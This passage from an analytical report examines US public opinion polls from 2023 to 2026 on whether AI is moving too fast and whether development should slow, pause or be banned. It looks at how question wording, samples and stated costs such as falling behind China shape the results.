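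YouGov asked similar questions of its opt-in panel for *The Economist*. In a poll from 9 to 11 May, 71% thought AI was advancing too fast. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, 65% thought so, while 22% chose "about the right pace" and 1% "too slowly". The six-point drop may not reflect a change in opinion, because it could come from the sample or from differences in wording (YouGov describes the two questions only as similar).

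AP-NORC's poll of 24 to 28 September had results similar to Pew's. Labow reports that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

Pew and AP-NORC agree partly by coincidence. About 3% of AP-NORC's respondents gave none of the three answers, while 16% of Pew's were not sure. Among people who picked an answer, 75% of Pew's respondents and about 66% of AP-NORC's chose "too quickly." Either way, "too quickly" has a clear majority, but the size of that majority depends on how pollsters handle people who have no opinion.

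On 24 and 25 March 2026, Ipsos asked 1,085 adults whether they agreed that "The development of AI needs to slow down". Ipsos (2026) reports that 66% agreed and 28% disagreed. Only 31% agreed strongly, and 36% agreed somewhat. Ipsos had not asked the question before. Its sample came from online panels and other volunteers, so it reports a credibility interval (a model-based counterpart of the margin of error) of 3.6 points, or 5.1 after allowing for the weighting.

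In the same survey, 76% agreed that people need to keep up with advances in AI. Someone can hold both views, as a worker might want the technology to slow down but still take a course in it. Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI* also reports that 80% of respondents to an earlier Ipsos survey said the world was changing too fast. Some of the unease about AI's pace may therefore be unease about change in general, which would exist whatever AI companies did.

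Interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) telephoned 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, not as fast, or about as fast. Of those adults, 51% said "faster", 38% "about as fast" and 8% "not as fast". The question did not ask whether AI was moving too fast. Someone surprised by the pace could also welcome it, so the 51% is not evidence for or against slowing.

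### Regulation and general mood

Polls on regulation found majorities at least as large. Quinnipiac asked the same adults whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI, and 74% said it was not. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a University of Pennsylvania survey that asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65% of 1,330 adults chose "too little", and in June and July 68% of 1,320 did. Both times, 8% chose "too much".

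In Annenberg's poll, 69% of respondents expected AI to harm privacy and data security over the next ten years, the highest share for any harm. Another 61% expected it to harm children's safety online, and 58% expected it to harm jobs. A data protection law might satisfy many of these people without delaying any new model. Respondents also expected benefits, with 57% predicting a positive effect on medical research. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

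The 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August, also found support for regulation in both parties. The program's director, Steven Kull, said the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of unconstrained AI. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, the campaigning group behind the 2023 slowdown poll, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

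In a Gallup and Bentley University poll reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of both. The share who thought it did more harm than good rose most among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47%.

The main results, by type of question, are:

| Question | Poll and dates | Sample | Result |
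|---|---|---|---|
| **Is AI moving too fast?** | Sentience Institute (AIMS), May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults, opt-in | Too fast 49%, fine 30%, too slow 2.5%, not sure 19% |
| | Gottfried and colleagues (Pew), 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability-based | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| | YouGov for *The Economist*, 9–11 May 2026 | US adults, opt-in | Too fast 71%, too slow 2% |
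| | YouGov for *The Economist*, 29 May–1 June 2026 | US adults, opt-in | Too quickly 65%, about right 22%, too slowly 1% |
| | Labow (AP-NORC), 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, probability-based | Too quickly 64%, about right a quarter, too slowly 8% |
| **Should development slow?** | AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters, opt-in | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% (12% in AI Impacts' list) |
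| | Ipsos, 24–25 March 2026 | 1,085 adults, opt-in | Agree 66%, disagree 28% |
| **Should development stop?** | Sentience Institute (AIMS), May–July 2023 | 1,099 adults, opt-in | Ban smarter-than-human AI: 63% support |
| | Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults, text message and online panel | Superhuman AI: never 30%, only once shown safe 34% |
| **Is there enough regulation?** | Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults, random telephone dialling | Not enough 74%, enough 13% |
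| | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults, probability-based | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| **How do people feel about AI?** | GovAI, 2018 | 2,000 adults | Support developing AI 41%, oppose 22% |
| | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | US adults, probability-based | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, equally both 37% |
| | Gallup, 2026 | US adults | More harm than good 39%, equal 52%, more good than harm 9% |

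### Which trends rest on the same question?

The pace results in the table rise from 49% in 2023 to about 64% in 2026, but some of that 15-point gap could come from differences between the surveys. The AIMS survey used its own wording and commercial online panels, while Pew and AP-NORC used other wordings and probability-based panels. A real increase is plausible, because AI became far more capable and more widely used in those three years. To measure a trend, a pollster would need to ask the same question about pace repeatedly.

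Some of the broader questions do have such a record:

- Pew's question on concern and excitement gave 38% more concerned in December 2022, then 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. An earlier figure of 37%, from November 2021, came from a different wording.
- Gallup's share for "more harm than good" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.
- Quinnipiac's share for "not doing enough" regulation rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.
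- GovAI's statement on careful management rose from 83% agreement in 2018 to 91% in 2023.

These series differ on how much changed between 2025 and 2026. Pew's rose by two points, within the usual noise, and Gallup's by eight. Quinnipiac found a larger rise, from 44% to 55%, in the share saying AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Part of that rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The questions may also measure different feelings. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could not report more worry in Pew's three categories, but could move from "equal" to "more harm" in Gallup's. Pew's small change is therefore compatible with concern deepening among people who were already concerned.

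Quinnipiac's five-point rise on regulation is borderline statistically significant. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the 2025 poll had a similar one, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.7 points.

Annenberg's study is the most informative about change, because 1,241 people answered in both waves. The share choosing "too little" regulation rose by 2.5 points between the waves (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). Tracking the same individuals gave a rise of 3.4 points. Both intervals include zero, the second only narrowly. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

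### Probability-based and opt-in samples

Probability-based and opt-in polls gave similar answers on the pace of AI in 2026. The probability-based polls found that 63% and 64% of people thought AI was moving too quickly, and YouGov's opt-in polls found 65% and 71%. These questions asked people to choose between speeds, so careless respondents who tend to say yes matter less. They matter more for the Ipsos poll, which asked whether people agreed that AI needs to slow down, but its 66% is in line with the others.

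Two polls can differ by more than this even when both use random selection. Quinnipiac's 74% and Annenberg's 65% on regulation came from surveys only weeks apart in early 2026. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, while Annenberg's respondents answered online, and the questions offered different choices. Annenberg's included "about the right amount", which 26% chose, whereas 13% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought the government was doing enough.

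None of these pollsters asked both kinds of sample the same question about pace at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the panel. Differences in wording could easily mask a bias of three or four points in the opt-in polls, but a bias that size would not turn any of their majorities on pace into a minority.

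## How far does the wording of the question change the answer?

Every majority in the polls on slowing AI depends partly on how the question was worded. The most reliable way to measure this effect is a split-sample experiment, which randomly gives different groups different versions of a question. In April 2023, YouGov ran one on the six-month pause, and support barely changed between versions. On other questions about AI, results have differed by about 40 points when pollsters changed the description of the technology or the answer options.

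### The pause polls of April 2023

YouGov (2023) first asked about the pause on 3 April, twelve days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter. It told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of these adults, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it (4% strongly, 9% somewhat) and 18% were not sure.

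The text gave the supporters' reasons but mentioned no opponents. After feedback from journalists and social media users, YouGov ran another poll from 7 to 11 April and randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions:

- The bare question, with nothing about the letter: 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it.
- The text from 3 April: 61% supported a pause and 19% opposed it.
- The text from 3 April plus a sentence about critics, who said that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits: 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

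YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested.

The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. About 333 people read each version. For two groups of that size, with support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 7.4 percentage points

and weighting makes it a little larger. The biggest gap YouGov found was 4 points. If mentioning the technology leaders really added 5 points to support, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in four. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 11. YouGov could have learned much more on 3 April by splitting its 20,810 respondents into three groups, since a gap of 1.6 points would then have stood out from chance.

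The same text also got different results in the two polls. Support fell from 69% on 3 April to 61% a few days later, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points. The later poll included only citizens, and the letter was no longer fresh news. YouGov had also changed the order of the questions. On 3 April, people first said how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. In the later poll, they first considered nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI. Support was lower in the later poll even though thinking about extinction might be expected to make a pause more attractive.

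On 14 April, the think tank Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults using a more balanced text. According to *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), the text credited the letter to "some" technology leaders, rather than to more than 1,000, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. The poll also offered a neutral answer. An estimated 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

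Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral text might explain the lower support. This is plausible, because YouGov's critics had been anonymous, while Rethink's opponents had the same standing as the supporters. But Rethink also used a different kind of sample, drawn from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for small payments. Elsey and Moss then modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, and used census data to estimate what the whole population would say.

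The neutral option explains less of the gap than it seems to. In Rethink's poll, 24% took no side, only 6 points more than the 18% in YouGov's first poll. Among people who took a side, support was 84% in YouGov's first poll (69 / (69 + 13)) and 67% in Rethink's (51 / (51 + 25)). These two shares would match if the neutral option had drawn the same proportion of supporters as of opponents.

Later pause polls fit the same pattern. AI Impacts lists a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 49% supported and 25% opposed "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". According to *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), the survey firm Verasight told 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are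 in place. The question mentioned no opposing experts, and 67% were in favour and 16% against.

| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | No side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 1,000 leaders and their fears | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Bare question | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| | 1,000 leaders and their fears | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
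| | Leaders and critics | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April 2023 | Some leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | "Legally enforced" pause | 49% | 25% | 26% | 66% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Some experts for, until rules are stronger | 67% | 16% | 17% | 81% |

Support is highest where people read only the case for a pause. Even at the lowest figures in the table, supporters outnumber opponents about two to one. None of these texts include a specific downside of a pause, such as losing ground to China.

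### Does AI do more good than harm?

Polls from the same months differed much more on a broader question, whether AI would do more good or harm to society. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 adults between 26 and 30 January and found that 9% expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good and 46% expected equal amounts. In Rethink's April poll, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance cannot explain the 39-point gap between the shares expecting more good.

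The pollsters described AI differently. Monmouth's interviewers first defined it as the ability of machines to think and make decisions much as people do, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". They then asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to" develop such computers. This wording made AI sound like a future invention, although ChatGPT had been out for two months and 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. Elsey and Moss suspected that Monmouth's definition brought hostile machines to mind.

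The answer options also differed. Monmouth offered only "more good", "more harm" and "about equal", while Rethink let people say how much more good or harm they expected. Someone who expects AI to do slightly more good than harm may choose "about equal" from Monmouth's list but "more good" from Rethink's.

This cannot fully explain the gap, though. Rethink's middle group was 27 points smaller than Monmouth's. If all 27 points had moved to "more good", Monmouth's share for that answer would have risen from 9% to 36%, still 12 points short of Rethink's 48%. Most of the remaining gap must reflect a smaller share expecting harm, which finer answer options alone would not produce.

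Differences in the samples or the timing may account for some of it. Both pollsters also asked, in nearly the same words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% against, while Rethink found 70% in favour and 21% against. The 15-point gap in support probably came from the two and a half months between the polls, the difference between telephone and online polling, or the kinds of people who answered. Rethink's respondents were both more hopeful about AI than Monmouth's and more supportive of regulating it, so optimism about AI does not imply opposition to regulation.

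Monmouth University had asked its question about good and harm before, in a spring 2015 poll of 1,005 adults. *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports nearly the same results from that poll and cites a 1987 poll by the firm Cambridge Reports.

| Poll | More good | Equal | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Reports, 1987 | 20% | 29% | 39% |
| Monmouth University, March–April 2015 | 11% | 43% | 42% |
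| Monmouth University, January 2023 | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | 48% | 19% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 34% | not offered | 55% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 9% | 52% | 39% |

Over 36 years the share expecting more harm stayed between 39% and 42%, while AI went from a specialist research field to a product that millions of people used. Such steady answers probably reflect a general attitude to thinking machines more than a judgement of any particular system. Gallup's result for 2026 is close to Monmouth's for 2023, so Rethink's 48% is the outlier in the table. Monmouth's reference to computers thinking for themselves may therefore have affected answers less than Elsey and Moss supposed.

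Middle answers seem to attract optimists in particular. Quinnipiac University asked about harm and good in people's own day-to-day lives and offered no "equal" answer. Among respondents who took a side, 38% chose "more good", compared with 19% in Gallup's poll, which had a middle answer. The questions also differ in subject, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys with random samples and different questions. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the margin varied widely.

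A question about favourability gives a more positive picture than one about pace. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in a survey from 1 to 5 October 2026. A month earlier the figures were 42% and 51%. Someone who likes using a chatbot can view AI favourably and still worry about where it is heading, so favourability is a poor substitute for a question about pace.

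### Opinions about an invented law

Some of the answers about a pause were probably pseudo-opinions, like the ones George Bishop and colleagues collected about the invented Public Affairs Act in a 1980 study in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The share of people who took a side fell from about a third to one in ten when interviewers offered them the chance to say they had no opinion before asking for their view. Other researchers found a similar drop for real but obscure bills on monetary control and agricultural trade.

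Pollsters use a filter to tell people in advance that having no opinion is acceptable. YouGov's "not sure" option was weaker because it appeared alongside the substantive answers.

Pseudo-opinions can distort a result in either direction. Suppose 30% of the people who answered YouGov's bare question, where 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it, had invented their answers. If they had split evenly, removing them would leave 42% in favour and 7% against, so real opinion would be much more lopsided than the poll showed. If they had all said yes, because a pause sounds cautious and harmless, removing them would leave 27% in favour and 22% against, a lead of only five points.

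In Monmouth's 2015 poll, about 35% of respondents had heard nothing at all about recent developments in AI. Of this group, 95% still gave a view on whether it would do more good or harm, and 51% expected more harm, compared with 33% of those who had heard a lot. The interviewer had just read them a definition of AI, so they were mostly judging that definition.

Naming a specific danger can also prompt concern. In YouGov's April 2023 experiment, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it.

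Other findings suggest that many opinions on the pause were real. In YouGov's experiment, people who often used AI tools were much less likely than other Americans to be unsure, at least as likely to support a pause, and more likely to oppose one. In Rethink's poll, people who expected AI to do harm or cause extinction were more likely to support a pause, while people who clearly expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Random answers would not line up with people's other beliefs in this way. Elsey and Moss still thought more work was needed to rule out pseudo-opinions, and began interviewing people to learn how they thought about the questions.

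People can't tell from the name what the Public Affairs Act, an invented law, would do, but someone who has never heard of the March letter can understand "six-month pause" and form a reasonable opinion in a few seconds. That opinion is easier to change than a settled one, so it is weak evidence of how the person would respond to a real campaign.

### Agreeing with a statement and choosing between two

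Many polls on AI present a statement and ask whether people agree, which invites people to say yes whatever the statement is, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported regulation that slows AI and 37% opposed it, so at most 63% could have supported it without also saying they opposed it. That share would be 34% if everyone who said they opposed it had also said they supported it.

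Bullock and colleagues reduced this problem in their score for slowing by reversing the scale of the statement opposing regulation. Someone who strongly agreed with all three statements would get 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5, which is above the midpoint of 4. Their score for banning contains no reversed statement, so someone who strongly agreed with every statement in it would get the maximum of 7. Acquiescence could therefore inflate support for bans more than support for slowing.

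People can agree with two seemingly conflicting statements for reasons other than acquiescence. From February to April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,800 American adults to rate several statements about AI from −3 to +3. Half of them read a statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and rated it 1.4 on average. The other half read a version that put those problems ahead of more speculative dangers, and rated it 1.0. People who agreed with the second version also tended to agree that AI poses significant danger, although the two seem to conflict. But they tended to disagree with a statement in favour of speeding up AI, which people who agree with everything would have accepted. This fits acquiescence less well than it fits Rethink's explanation that the public worries about AI in general and does not divide the risks into competing groups as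 specialists do.

A forced-choice question offers two statements and no middle answer. This avoids acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, but the result depends on which alternative is offered. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute interpreted the first result as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

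Answers about local data centres followed the same pattern. The wording of the ban was identical, but 57% supported it when the alternative was data centres with no rules specific to AI, and 38% did when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

The competing options were not equally attractive. The standards option named benefits, such as preventing AI from helping to build biological weapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The guardrails for data centres included job protections such as worker retraining. A voter who wanted these protections could reasonably choose them over a ban, whatever they thought about the pace of AI.

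The same survey also asked whether people agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. About 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. This condition closely resembles the temporary ban that only 21% preferred to standards, though the ban had a lower threshold, covering any AI stronger than today's systems. Many voters evidently accept a halt in principle but prefer something milder when they can have it, so the 82% alone would overstate the demand for a halt, while the 21% leaves out many people who would tolerate one.

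### Sponsors

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for caution, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny. AI Impacts collected 28 surveys from 2023 and warned that other groups behind them, including Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, might also have agendas. Even an honest sponsor can influence a poll by deciding what to ask, which alternatives to offer and which results to put in the headline.

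The institute's 2023 poll found far more support for slowing AI than Public First's, partly because Public First let people choose to keep the present pace. If we exclude people who wanted no change, 86% of the institute's respondents preferred slowing, compared with 75% of Public First's. The remaining 11-point gap could come from sponsorship, wording or sampling.

Sponsored polls do not always favour the sponsor's cause. The institute also commissioned the question about a legally enforced pause, which had the lowest support of any pause question in the table. Some polls from commercial firms also use loaded words. In 2023 Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% chose "unchecked development of AI" while 21% chose government regulation slowing it down. "Unchecked" suggests that something has already gone wrong. Data for Progress gave people one message for slowing AI and one against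 it, and 56% agreed with the first and 35% with the second.

### "AI", "superintelligence", "pause" and "ban"

Changing the name of the technology affects the answers to some questions much more than others. In GovAI's 2018 survey, people wanted careful management of robots about as much as of AI. But another experiment in the survey randomly gave respondents the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" and asked which of ten applications used it. The term changed the answers for nine of the ten, including Google Search and industrial robots. People can therefore be thinking of different technologies and still agree that they need careful management.

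Support was lower when the question asked about more capable machines. The same respondents rated the development of high-level machine intelligence 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than the development of AI in general. The gap is small but far larger than its margin of error of 0.04.

A broad question about AI development can also get more favorable answers than a question about its speed. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports weekly surveys from 2020 to 2022 that asked Americans how much they supported or opposed developing AI. On average they supported it, which is compatible with majorities now saying that AI is moving too fast.

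People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Second Raven's newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* contrasts two 2025 polls. Ipsos found Americans nearly evenly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more concern than excitement about AI. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of, and concluded that they were not all judging the same "AI". The study is small, but its conclusion agrees with that of GovAI's larger experiment.

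"Ban" tends to draw less support than "slow" or "pause" when people can choose. AI Impacts concluded from 2023 surveys that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. But polls that mention a ban usually also change what the policy covers, how long it lasts or what would end it. To isolate the word's effect, a pollster would have to describe one policy in full and call it a "pause" for half the sample and a "ban" for the other half.

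"Superintelligence" has become harder to use in a poll since September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence". eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) quotes Trump's complaint that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thought if "artificial" already frightened people, "super" would be "far more worrisome". A split-sample experiment could test his guess.

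The new usage affects what respondents understand more than how they feel. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Researchers use "superintelligent" for systems far more capable than people, but a voter who had been following the president might have taken it to mean ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll defined "superhuman AI" before asking about it. Pollsters who repeat such questions without a definition may record a change in opinion when only the meaning of the word has changed.

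## Does support hold when slowing AI has a stated cost?

Slowing AI could delay new medicines, reduce economic growth or let another country take the lead. People who support slowing AI may not have thought about these drawbacks, so some pollsters include one in the question. Most Americans still choose caution when the drawback is a vague delay. When it is falling behind China, results range from a majority for caution to an even split. No pollster seems to have named a large sum of money as the drawback.

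### Later breakthroughs and slower innovation

The 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll asked how companies should develop AI. According to Axios' *Americans to business*, 77% of Americans wanted companies to go slowly and "get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs". The other 23% wanted them to move quickly, "even at the price of mistakes along the way". Support for going slowly was highest among baby boomers, at 91%, and lowest among millennials, at 63%.

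Both options mention a drawback, but the slow option also implies that companies will get AI right if they take their time, though slow companies can fail too. The slow option's drawback is also abstract. If a pollster who opposed restraint had offered "release AI tools quickly so that patients get new treatments sooner" against "hold them back for testing while patients wait", the slower option would probably have won by much less. The two shares add up to 100%, so the 77% may include some people with no real opinion.

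In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. The survey question treated the two sides more equally, because each option stated its own drawback. According to Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80% of adults thought the government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development "even if it means reducing rules", and 11% were unsure. Given the sponsor's interest in competition, the question is unlikely to have been deliberately worded to favour caution.

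The wording still slightly favored the cautious side. "Maintain" suggests that the country already has such rules and that choosing speed means giving them up, but Time magazine had noted in 2024 that the United States had no comprehensive AI regulation. The survey did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of the security of their bank details.

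In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Support was about 17 points lower when rules meant slower development, a rough measure of how much the slowdown mattered. Only 9% chose speed, so many of the people who no longer supported rules were unsure rather than opposed.

Other polls that stated a downside also found majorities for caution. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* describes a March 2025 poll in which 62% of voters wanted strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", while 20% preferred fewer rules even if AI became riskier. Support may have been lower than in Gallup's survey because strict rules go further than keeping existing ones. The research firm Logit Group found 78% in favour of stronger oversight, even at the expense of innovation or global competitiveness.

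The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that many respondents to a Program for Public Consultation survey were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities still favoured five proposals that were before Congress. This suggests that people can accept that regulation has a real downside and still think it worthwhile, at least when nobody says how large the downside is.

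### "Careful" against "rapid"

In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters what the top priority of US policy on AI development should be. The topline from Fox News (2025) gives the two options:

- "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (19%)
- "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" (80%)

Each option mentions a benefit but no cost. A voter could choose careful development and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway. "Careful" also sounds good, since hardly anyone wants careless development. The interviewers had just asked whether AI would increase income inequality and whom voters trusted to regulate it, which may have drawn voters' attention to problems.

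Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, described the 80% as favouring a slower pace, although neither option mentions slowing down. The result is better evidence that voters reject racing China as the main goal of policy than that they would accept losing the race.

Fox News got the same 80% to 19% split in May 2026 when it asked whether regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest or promoting innovation, but the age pattern was different. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose careful development. In May, 66% of the under-30s put the public interest first, compared with 88% of the oldest group (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Younger voters may be less willing to give up innovation, and older voters less willing to give up a lead over China. If so, age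 groups can disagree about which costs are acceptable even when the overall totals are identical.

### Rating goals one at a time

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, in which most adults said AI was developing too quickly, also asked people to rate goals for the government's approach to AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. Labow notes that Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but differed more over competition with other countries.

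Human control clearly got higher ratings than competition, but people who rate goals separately can give every goal the top mark. Suppose the exact figures were 80% for human control and 47% for competing with China. Then at least 27% of adults, and as many as 47%, rated both highly, and we can't tell from the ratings which goal they would give up. It's possible that all 47% rated both highly and would give up control to stay ahead of China, which would leave only 33% who rated control highly and would keep it.

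The same problem affects polls that seem to show enthusiasm for an AI race. In a RAND survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, 72% rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concluded that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be a top national priority. But RAND didn't ask people to weigh leadership against anything else. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% would keep safety rules even if that slowed development. At least 59% must have given both answers, so most adults chose the rules even though they valued leadership.

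The response scale also affects the results. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults thought US leadership in AI was extremely or very important, while 22% thought it was not too important or not important at all. The 43% is close to AP-NORC's result on competing with China and far below RAND's 72%, which counted everyone who rated leadership even slightly above the middle of the scale.

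### Falling behind China

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China, Tom Swartz of the firm reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. In another of the firm's surveys a year earlier, most voters wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. Most also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

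Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found less support among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024. Only 13% of them wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, and about three quarters wanted strict regulations or broad principles. Support for safety was lower when the question mentioned China. Among Trump voters outside his MAGA movement, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first "even if that means China develops faster". MAGA supporters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing the fastest development to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Support for safety was thus about 20 points below three quarters in the first group and 30 points below in the second, though the questions differ and the three-quarters figure covers both groups together.

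Support for restraint was weakest in a September Politico Poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. This question was about slowing down itself, whereas the Change Research question was about stricter rules. Many people may hope that good rules would slow AI only a little, and that hope is harder to keep when the question is explicitly about slowing down.

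Questions about China also combine two reasons for opposing a slowdown. Some voters may value the American lead for its own sake, while others may think slowing down is futile if Chinese companies carry on. Asking about a joint slowdown by both countries could separate these groups, but it is unclear how many voters would support one. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently.

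Many respondents do not know whether the United States has a lead in AI to lose. In Gallup's survey, 32% were unsure how the country was doing against others, 22% thought it was falling behind, and 12% thought it was moving ahead. Explaining this trade-off is not a new problem. GovAI's 2018 survey included an experiment on a US–China arms race. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, also from GovAI, concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

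### An experiment in seven countries

The closest thing to a controlled test is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, which covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each topic, they read similar amounts about benefits and risks, including economic growth for the workplace.

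People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When both aim at safety, one of them must win and the other must lose, so safety proposals win half the time whatever people think. If x is the share who choose safety when the aims differ, then

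0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57x = 0.56

and x is a little over 60%.

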